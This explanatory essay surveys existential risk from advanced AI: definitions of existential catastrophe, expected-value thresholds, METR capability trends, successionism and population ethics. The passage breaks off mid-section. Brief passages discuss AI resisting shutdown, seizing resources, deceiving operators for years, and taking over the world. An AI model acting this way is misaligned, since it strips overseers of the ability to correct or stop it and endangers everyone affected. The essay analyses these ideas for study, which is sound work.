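# Existential risk from advanced AI: what the term means, how it differs from sectoral AI harms, and why it is compared to nuclear risk

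## Background: risk, catastrophe and AI more capable than people

Existential risk from advanced AI is the chance that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of the value humanity's future could have had. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity. The mathematician Alan Turing warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, cautioned against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied terms for discussing the subject. It also lists ways in which intelligent life on Earth might come to a sudden end, ranked roughly by probability, with "badly programmed superintelligence"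 two places below nuclear war.

Most public argument about AI concerns more immediate harms, such as a benefits system that discriminates against some claimants or a company that leaks personal data. These are sectoral AI harms, meaning damage from an AI system within one area of use. They already happen, whereas an existential catastrophe has never happened. People often use the word "risk" for both, although the ideas are quite different.

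### What "risk" can mean

Kasirzadeh separates four meanings of "risk". It can mean an unwanted event that may happen, as when someone calls power-seeking AI systems an existential risk to humanity. It can mean the cause of an unwanted event, such as insufficient testing when a company deploys a generative model. It can mean a probability, as in "the risk that this model answers a query wrongly is about 5%". It can also mean the probability multiplied by the harm. In Kasirzadeh's example, a medical chatbot gives incorrect advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the risk is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 per consultation.

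When a possible harm is very large, its probability can be low while its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the harm, is high. Suppose one system has a 5% chance of a mistake that costs $100, and another has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that costs $1 million. The first system is fifty times more likely to go wrong, but its expected loss is $5, compared with $1,000 for the second. Much of the disagreement over AI comes from using "risk" in these two senses. Two people may agree on every fact, yet one calls the risk small because catastrophe is improbable, while the other calls it the gravest risk there is because even a modest probability of such a large loss gives a very large expected loss.

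An existential catastrophe is the event itself, and existential risk is the chance that it happens. An expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe by counting cases, as they can estimate a chatbot's error rate by marking its answers to ten thousand questions. Kasirzadeh notes that numerical methods depend on data that are scarce or unreliable for unprecedented events. Bostrom accepts this and treats the probability as subjective, meaning the best current estimate given what people know. For example, he counts the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some subjective probability at the time that it would ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have done so. This is a reasonable way to make decisions under ignorance,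 but it sets a low bar, since almost any frightening idea has some probability until somebody refutes it. The quality of an estimate therefore depends on the reasons behind it.

### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group in danger, intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, and probability is the subjective estimate just described. With probability set aside, three levels of scope and two of intensity make a grid of six boxes, which Bostrom fills with these examples:

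| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable harm can be very destructive, but its victims can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, greatly reducing their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Besides death, Bostrom lists permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a single person, and permanent enslavement as terminal for a people.

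Existential risk sits in the bottom right-hand box, global in scope and terminal in intensity. Bostrom puts a world war fought with conventional weapons in the box to its left, along with even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He calls such events extremely horrible and notes that they would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. The grid sorts events by whether the group in danger could recover rather than by how much suffering they cause, and it is hard to judge in advance whether humanity as a whole could recover.

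### Extinction, existential and global catastrophic risk

Writers on AI often treat three related terms as interchangeable. Extinction risk, the narrowest, is the chance that no humans or human descendants survive. Existential risk also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it.

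Consider a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population and then burned out. That would be a global catastrophe, but if societies rebuilt over the following century it would be neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe with billions of people still alive. It is a case of lock-in, a state of the world that becomes practically impossible to change. The death of the last human would fall under all three terms. (Formal definitions differ in their details, for instance over whether they speak of humanity or of all intelligent life that began on Earth.)

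In a forecast, a person's estimate of existential risk should never be lower than their estimate of extinction risk, because existential risk includes extinction as well as other outcomes. It may be much higher. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone can consistently think it is fairly likely to leave humanity permanently in a bad state.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

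A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, but they are not considered superintelligent because they can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to a system about as capable as a person. Traditional arguments about existential risk concern AGI or superintelligence, though Kasirzadeh observes that some authors think a system with extreme abilities in only a few domains could be dangerous enough to pose such a risk.

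Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. In Bostrom's example, people specify a goal badly. They give a system a problem to solve, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attributes a similar thought experiment to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers.

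These stories rely on two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent system does not necessarily have better goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many of the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful for very different goals. If both are true, pursuing a harmless-sounding goal could have lethal results. Neither thesis is an observation about existing machines, and philosophers have criticised both.

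Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Misalignment would then become a danger on the largest scale, because operators can repair a misaligned system and try again only as long as they can switch it off. A capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot finish its task once it has stopped running. Whether it could succeed depends on how its abilities compare with those of the people trying to stop it, which is why the argument relies so heavily on superintelligence.

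Loss of control is different from existential catastrophe. People might lose control of some AI systems for a while and then regain it. A catastrophe also doesn't require loss of control or misalignment, because a dictator or terrorist could in principle use a perfectly obedient AI to cause one.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

No publicly known AI system is a superintelligence. People disagree about how far off one may be, but AI has recently been improving fast. The best-known measure of this pace comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human working time. A model's time horizon is the task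 length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours is a roughly 32-fold increase, or five doublings in twenty months. That is one doubling about every four months, which agrees fairly well with the paper's estimate, although the change of tasks makes the comparison approximate.

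METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also does not mean that a model can do everything a professional does in 27 hours. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. A model's performance is uneven even within its range. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

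On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts how independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. An AI system has therefore helped to do what Minsky's imaginary machine set out to do, without taking over the Earth's resources. This is only weak evidence against the thought experiment, because Minsky's machine acts on its own and has the power to take what it needs. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Alpöge's account, a human guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, as summarised in *AI-assisted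 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

AI systems also speed up the making of better AI systems. METR examined this effect at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues, who are professional forecasters of AI progress, concluded that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Outsiders can do little to check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

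There is also good evidence on the other side, mostly from work that no program can mark right or wrong. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports both results, and adds that newer models had moved on evaluation design from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong, at the research group Epoch AI, tested six leading models on the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer for particular models from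 general capability scores, at 80% reliability, with figures that OpenAI and Google published for real work inside the two companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Models have become very good at long tasks with checkable answers but are still less reliable at tasks where success is a matter of judgment. A superintelligence would have to excel at nearly everything, so this weakness is evidence against the forecasts with the earliest dates. It is less reassuring about the longer run, because models are also improving at judgment, though they started from a lower level and their progress is harder to measure.

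A forecast of when such systems will arrive does not establish what kind of danger they would pose. How does existential risk differ from the other harms that AI does, and could enough of those harms add up to it? In 2023, AI scientists and company heads made the comparison with nuclear war famous in a one-sentence statement on extinction. Does the comparison show that the two threats are alike in how they kill, in how likely they are, or only in how seriously governments should take them?

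## What counts as an existential catastrophe

An estimate of existential risk means little without a definition of existential catastrophe. The short definition, extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's value, is good enough for most purposes. But it does not specify how much counts as "most", what "permanent" means when the future is uncertain, or whether a civilisation of machines could be part of humanity's future. Philosophers have tried to answer these questions by testing definitions on imaginary cases, many of them about world dictatorships.

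### Extinction alone

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. This definition is clear-cut and easy to understand.

This definition still needs refining, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a different species, that need not be a loss either. Earth becoming uninhabitable would not matter if people had already built equally good settlements elsewhere. But a flourishing alien civilisation in a distant galaxy would not make human extinction any less of a loss. Greaves arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating,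 intelligent, sentient life", where sentient means capable of feeling.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give a counterexample to definitions that count only extinction as an existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime takes control of Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts and the ash causes farming to fail for decades, killing everyone. Under such a definition, the existential catastrophe was the eruption rather than the takeover. But the takeover did most of the damage, because once the regime was secure, something was eventually going to wipe humanity out.

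Greaves adds two cases in which people survive. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small group of survivors might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people Earth can support without hastening extinction.

Some writers still focus only on extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) does so to be concrete and to avoid digressions about what else would be a global catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because "existential risk" is jargon.

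### Lost potential

Bostrom's original 2002 definition of existential risk covers any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he revised the definition to require that the extinction be premature and that the potential be for "desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because a civilisation can also have potential for cruelty, and losing that would not be a catastrophe.

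In one example, a regime that nobody can escape rules humanity until a volcanic eruption kills everyone. By Bostrom's definition, the existential catastrophe is rightly the regime's takeover, because that is when humanity permanently loses its potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then give humanity a slight chance of escaping the regime. If the takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, the definition excludes the kind of event it was meant to cover. If it does count and people later escape, the loss was not permanent, even though the definition requires it to be.

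The difficulty comes from treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) mentions a simple way to make the word more precise, which is to equate potential with the value of the best future still open. On this reading, an existential catastrophe happens when the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one previously available.

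Greaves rejects it using a version of the same dictatorship example, in which the chance of overthrowing the regime is about 1%. The best possible future is then as good as it ever was, so by this measure humanity has lost no potential, which can't be right. Her other objection is that physics may never make a future strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. Potential in this sense would then never fall. Carlsmith's working definition avoids this problem by referring to the paths along which civilisation could "realistically" develop. But a realistic future is one that isn't too improbable, so the definition already relies on probabilities, and it is simpler to use them explicitly.

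Another reading equates potential with how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too, because people fear many outcomes on the grounds that humanity would not act well. Under a dictatorship, for example, the best possible course of action would include the dictators resigning, so humanity's potential could remain high on this reading even if they never would.

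### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. A takeover that people have only a slight chance of escaping counts because it removes most of the expected value. If that chance later disappears, most of the remaining expected value is lost too, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people do escape, the expected value rises again, but the takeover still counts as an existential catastrophe.

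In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) nevertheless returns to potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately does not specify how the set of possible futures determines that potential. The Convergence Analysis essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the passages in which he explains the definition. Ord stipulates that the destruction can be complete or nearly complete, so "some remote chance of recovery" may remain. He leaves the threshold vague, but says that most of the potential must be gone and very little left.

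Ord's definition also covers events that would not look like catastrophes. If humanity's potential is far greater than anything it has achieved, permanently locking in the world as it is now would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term result may be terrible.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the definition to separate "strict" loss of control over AI, where nobody can contain the harm, from "bounded" forms that people could eventually reverse. This distinction is sensible, though it might be hard to apply during a real emergency.

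### Greaves's inequality

Greaves thinks that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, and that talking about expected value directly is less confusing. She first considers whether to judge an event by what actually follows from it or by what one could expect to follow. If we judge by what actually follows, helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe. It slightly alters who meets whom, and so which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent tyranny. Greaves calls this result "arguably a little strange", since nobody could have predicted the tyranny and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly. Judging the act by what one could expect to follow avoids this problem.

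Her test compares an event with immediate, painless human extinction. Let E be the expected value of everything as things stand, E(C) the expected value if some event C happens, and E(X) the expected value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

where α (alpha) is a large fraction. In words, an event qualifies if the expected value it removes is more than a fraction α of what immediate painless extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, because the everyday idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

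The comparison with extinction does two jobs. It leaves out any value that has nothing to do with humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. It also gives the scale a fixed point, without which nobody could say what fraction of the value had gone. (Whether 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10 depends on where the thermometer puts its zero.)

Suppose that humanity's future has an expected value of 100 and that extinction has a value of 0. A regime then takes over. People have a 10% chance of escaping it and getting a future worth 100, and a 90% chance of never escaping and getting a future worth 5. The expected value is now 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, so the takeover has removed 85.5% of the original value. That is an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. If escape then becomes impossible, the expected value falls from 14.5 to 5, a loss of 65.5%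 of what was left.

| Event | Before | After | Share lost | Counts at α = 0.5? | Counts at α = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with a 10% chance of escape | 100 | 14.5 | 85.5% | Yes | No |
| That chance then disappears | 14.5 | 5 | 65.5% | Yes | No |
| Takeover with a 1% chance of escape | 100 | 5.95 | 94.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover with no chance of escape | 100 | 5 | 95% | Yes | Yes |

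The choice of α affects which events count as existential catastrophes. At 0.9, neither of the first two events counts, although together they take humanity from 100 to 5 and a single event that did the same would count. A strict threshold can therefore miss a disaster that happens in stages. At 0.5, both events count, even though the takeover removes 85.5 points of value and the end of hope removes only 9.5, because the test measures each loss against the value remaining at the time.

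### A catastrophe that nobody notices

Greaves uses a case she calls "Secret lock-in" to show that there is more than one way to calculate E(C), the expected value if the event happens. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Suppose the rest of humanity then finds out. Is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

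Discovering that a regime has locked itself in does not seem to be an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe happened at the lock-in and the discovery only reveals it. But conditioning, a natural method of calculation, gives the opposite answer. Conditioning is the ordinary way to update on news, by ruling out every possibility that conflicts with what you have learned and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Imaging instead works out what would follow if the event happened while everything before it stayed the same. For example, if you learn that a barometer's needle has dropped, you should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down with your finger doesn't make a storm more likely.

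Suppose that before the discovery, people reasonably give the regime a 90% chance of falling, which would lead to a future worth 100, and a 10% chance of being permanent, which would lead to a future worth 5. The expected value is 90.5. If we treat the discovery as conclusive evidence that the regime is permanent, conditioning on it lowers the expected value to 5. That is a loss of about 94%, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe on either threshold. Under imaging, 90% of the probability stays with worlds in which the regime can still fall, because the discovery doesn't change what keeps the regime in power. In those worlds, the evidence is misleading. Unless the discovery causes despair that wrecks the resistance, the expected value stays at 90.5 and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

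Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she admits that the other answer would be acceptable because it would not lead anyone to spend resources badly. The distinction still matters for AI. If a test showed that a widely used system had been deceiving its operators for years, the result might be strong evidence that they had already lost control of it, but the test would not have caused the loss.

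Greaves's method relies on evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a person has, whether or not that person reasons well. This causes a problem for events that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010, the evidence of someone assessing it in 2023 would already include the takeover. Supposing that it happened would not change any probabilities, so the takeover would seem not to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's most direct answer is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover.

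The alternative is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended. The objective chance of recovery falls when the regime locks itself in, whether or not anyone knows, so there is no need for imaging. But these cannot be the chances of fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event could change it. They would have to be chances at the level of everyday life and politics, like the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy estimated at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves thinks such a definition could work, but it is hard to say which level of description should count, and she finds evidential probabilities simpler.

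Greaves's last amendment restores the requirement that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants, after which life returns to normal. This could lose as much expected value as extinction. But no realistic danger resembles this case, so Greaves limits the definition to permanent losses, which worsen humanity's prospects across its whole future. A takeover with a small chance of escape can still qualify, because the definition depends on how good later centuries can be expected to be.

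### Existential hope

An event can also greatly increase the expected value of the future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one existential hope. In the example above, escaping the regime raises the expected value from 14.5 to 100. The origin of life may have been a real eucatastrophe, and Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI as a possible future one.

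Reducing existential risk and increasing existential hope are often the same activity. Suppose advanced AI will lead to a future worth either 100 or 5, with equal probability. The expected value is 52.5. The good outcome would nearly double it and the bad one would remove about 90% of it, so any work that makes the good outcome more likely both reduces the risk and increases the hope. Now suppose the good outcome is already 99% likely. The expected value is 99.05, so the good outcome would add less than one point, while the bad one would remove 94. Only the catastrophe would be a major change, because the good outcome is roughly what everyone expects. People who are confident about AI and people who are frightened of it may therefore describe the same safety research very differently.

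### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". His 2013 paper replaced these with four plainer classes based on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens | An AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | A superintelligence with badly specified goals kills everyone |
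| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A war fought with AI weapons destroys industrial civilisation and nobody ever rebuilds it |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair | A dictatorship uses AI systems to enforce its rule for as long as civilisation lasts |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them | After centuries of prosperity, competition between AI-run organisations wears away everything people value |

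Ord instead uses three classes, based on what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation has taken a terrible form. In a more recent version, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it.

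Permanent stagnation can begin without a disaster. One of Ord's examples is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. If governments, frightened by an AI accident, imposed a ban on advanced technology that could never be lifted, the ban would be an existential catastrophe even though they meant it to prevent one, but a pause that later generations could end would not count.

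Some cases are hard to classify. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), imagine a misaligned superintelligence that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. If "humanity" means human beings, this is permanent stagnation, because the surviving humans never reach technological maturity. If it means all intelligent life that began on Earth, it includes the AI, and the case is a flawed realization.

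### Would AI successors count?

Most of these definitions use "humanity" in the wider sense. Bostrom explains that there is no reason to think the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. Ord, as quoted in a companion essay by Convergence Analysis, likewise says the word should include any new kinds of moral agents that humanity gives rise to.

In the best-known AI scenario, a superintelligence kills every human and carries on with its own projects. Strictly speaking, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have gone extinct, because the superintelligence would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. MacAskill and Assadi accept that even an AI takeover that killed all humans would not end human-originating civilisation. Bostrom's 2002 paper places badly programmed superintelligence among the "bangs", in which Earth-originating intelligent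 life does go extinct, but that doesn't quite fit a machine that survives. Anyone who calls such a takeover an existential catastrophe has to rely on the other half of Bostrom's definition and argue that the machine's future would be worth very little compared with ours.

That may well be true, but it needs an argument. Carlsmith treats it as a separate premise in his case for taking AI risk seriously, and notes that people can question it. Someone who is optimistic about the future that misaligned systems would create should think human disempowerment is much less bad. Greaves's definition of extinction helps a little because it counts only sentient beings as survivors, so a world containing only machines that feel nothing would count as extinct, however intelligent they were. But she adds that even this would not have to be an existential catastrophe if those machines went on to create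 large numbers of other beings with good lives.

The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether their lives would go well, and nobody yet knows how to find out. *ARCHES* raises an intermediate case, asking whether humanity would be extinct if no biological people remained but computer emulations of people were still running. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks who "us" refers to when people warn that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include superintelligent machines.

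Some people want AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity, where the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI ought to remain a tool. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that such ideas have gradually gained momentum, and warns that an ideology of handing humanity's goals over to AI may soon catch on. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people find relief in believing that replacement would be desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain why the view spreads, but it isn't evidence that the view is wrong.

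A stronger objection is that the successionists might be wrong about their successors and would be unable to undo the mistake. One of Ord's examples of a "desired dystopia" is a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with something they don't realise is much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. Suppose that humanity's future has an expected value of 100, and that a future of AI successors would be worth 100 if they had good lives and 0 if they felt nothing. If someone is 40% confident that the successors would have good lives, replacement has an expected value of 40. On Greaves's test, with α at 0.5, the replacement is an existential catastrophe given what people knew at the time, even if the successors turn out to be happy.

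Sienicki and Sienicki use definitions that don't require a theory of machine consciousness. They define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and they count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper. A world of contented people under the permanent care of a benevolent AI is therefore an existential catastrophe by definition. Some readers will accept that result, and others will want an argument for it.

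### Values inside the definition

The definitions from Bostrom to Greaves, except those limited to extinction, depend on judgments about what is good, so people with different values will apply them to different events. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both saw some advantages in a purely descriptive definition, since scientists often avoid openly evaluative terms and people who disagree about ethics might still agree on which events they were discussing. She is not convinced, because the only purely descriptive definitions she knows of concern extinction and leave out the dictatorships. She proposes keeping the evaluative concept as the reason for the research and letting scientists study particular events that seem likely to fall under it, such as AI-assisted lock-in.

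A threshold also has a drawback, because losses below it are not counted. Bostrom once proposed that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of a strong world government that would reduce this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but whose authoritarian rule would make every later period 5% worse. If a future without either problem is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it. Under Bostrom's rule, people should still accept the government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

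Bostrom wrote that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they do, since groups with different values might split the future's resources, and the result could be anywhere in between. Existential risk still matters under their argument, but lowering it is not always the same as improving the future.

The most serious difficulty is that Greaves's inequality compares events with premature extinction, so it identifies very bad events only if such extinction is itself very bad. She assumes this for simplicity and acknowledges that it is controversial. Some people disagree, for instance because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. For someone who thinks a painless extinction would be no loss, E − E(X) is zero, so any event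 that made the world even slightly worse would count as an existential catastrophe. Such a person can still fear a permanent global tyranny, but they need another way to measure how bad it would be.

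## Why the loss of the future weighs so heavily

Greaves's test measures other catastrophes against human extinction, so it matters how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He expected most people to say it is, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

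With 8 billion people alive, the first step costs 7.92 billion lives and the second costs another 80 million. If only living people count, the first step is 99 times worse. But the survivors of the first war could have descendants, and the second war leaves no survivors. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people, or ten thousand trillion, would otherwise live in the future. The second step then costs all of those lives as well, which makes it more than a million times worse than the first. (This assumes that the survivors rebuild. If they never did, the first war would already have destroyed much of the future.)

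### Bostrom's arithmetic

The figure of 10¹⁶ lives comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it at any one time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He considers this conservative because it ignores settling space and running minds as software.

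Bostrom then calculates the value of reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.999999%. That is a reduction in probability of 10⁻⁸, and multiplying it by 10¹⁶ lives gives 10⁸, or 100 million lives. Thorstad quotes this calculation in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* as a leading example of the reasoning he opposes.

Bostrom's practical conclusion is a rule of thumb called maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is meant for people acting out of impartial concern for everyone, and doesn't replace personal duties such as caring for one's children. It greatly simplifies decisions, because people following it only have to ask whether an action makes catastrophe less likely, not how good the surviving future would be.

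The arithmetic depends on three premises about value. The first is that the value of lives adds up, so two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one. The second is that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived. The third is that possible people count, so it is a loss if someone who would have had a good life is never born. Less obviously, the arithmetic also assumes that future lives will be good on the whole and that a tiny chance of an enormous gain is worth its full expected value. Critics have challenged all five assumptions.

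### People who might never exist

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who are never born aren't harmed by not existing, so on the simplest version of these views, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who are alive at the time. Greaves notes that the implications of person-affecting views in general are less clear, partly because there are many versions.

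The simplest version faces Parfit's non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. If a generation poisons the planet, the people born two centuries later may owe their existence to the policies that did it. As long as their lives are still worth living, the poisoning was not worse for any of them, yet most people think it was wrong. Defenders can reply that we must protect the interests of whoever will exist but have no duty to make sure that anyone does. This explains why the poisoning was wrong, but it still excludes Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives from the loss caused by extinction.

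Counting only living people can also lead to the opposite of caution, as Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows with a simple model. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

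(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. When Bostrom lets developers wait while safety research continues, some delay is often best, but usually no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high.

These thresholds depend heavily on a medical revolution that has not happened. They also show how leaving out possible people changes Parfit's comparison. Bostrom notes that x could equally be the expected share of the population that dies. Under the model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would therefore pass the test and be as good as one with a 96% chance of killing everyone and a 4% chance of killing no one. The first would leave 320 million people to carry on, while the second would probably leave nobody.

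In a reply to a critic of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though it may be part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Lives that are not worth adding

Someone who gives much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness can count every possible person and still not regret extinction. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 future lives are happy and one is miserable, and that preventing one miserable life matters as much as creating 100 happy ones. Every hundred lives then have a total value of 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing, and a future with 10¹⁶ lives is a million times worse than one with 10¹⁰.

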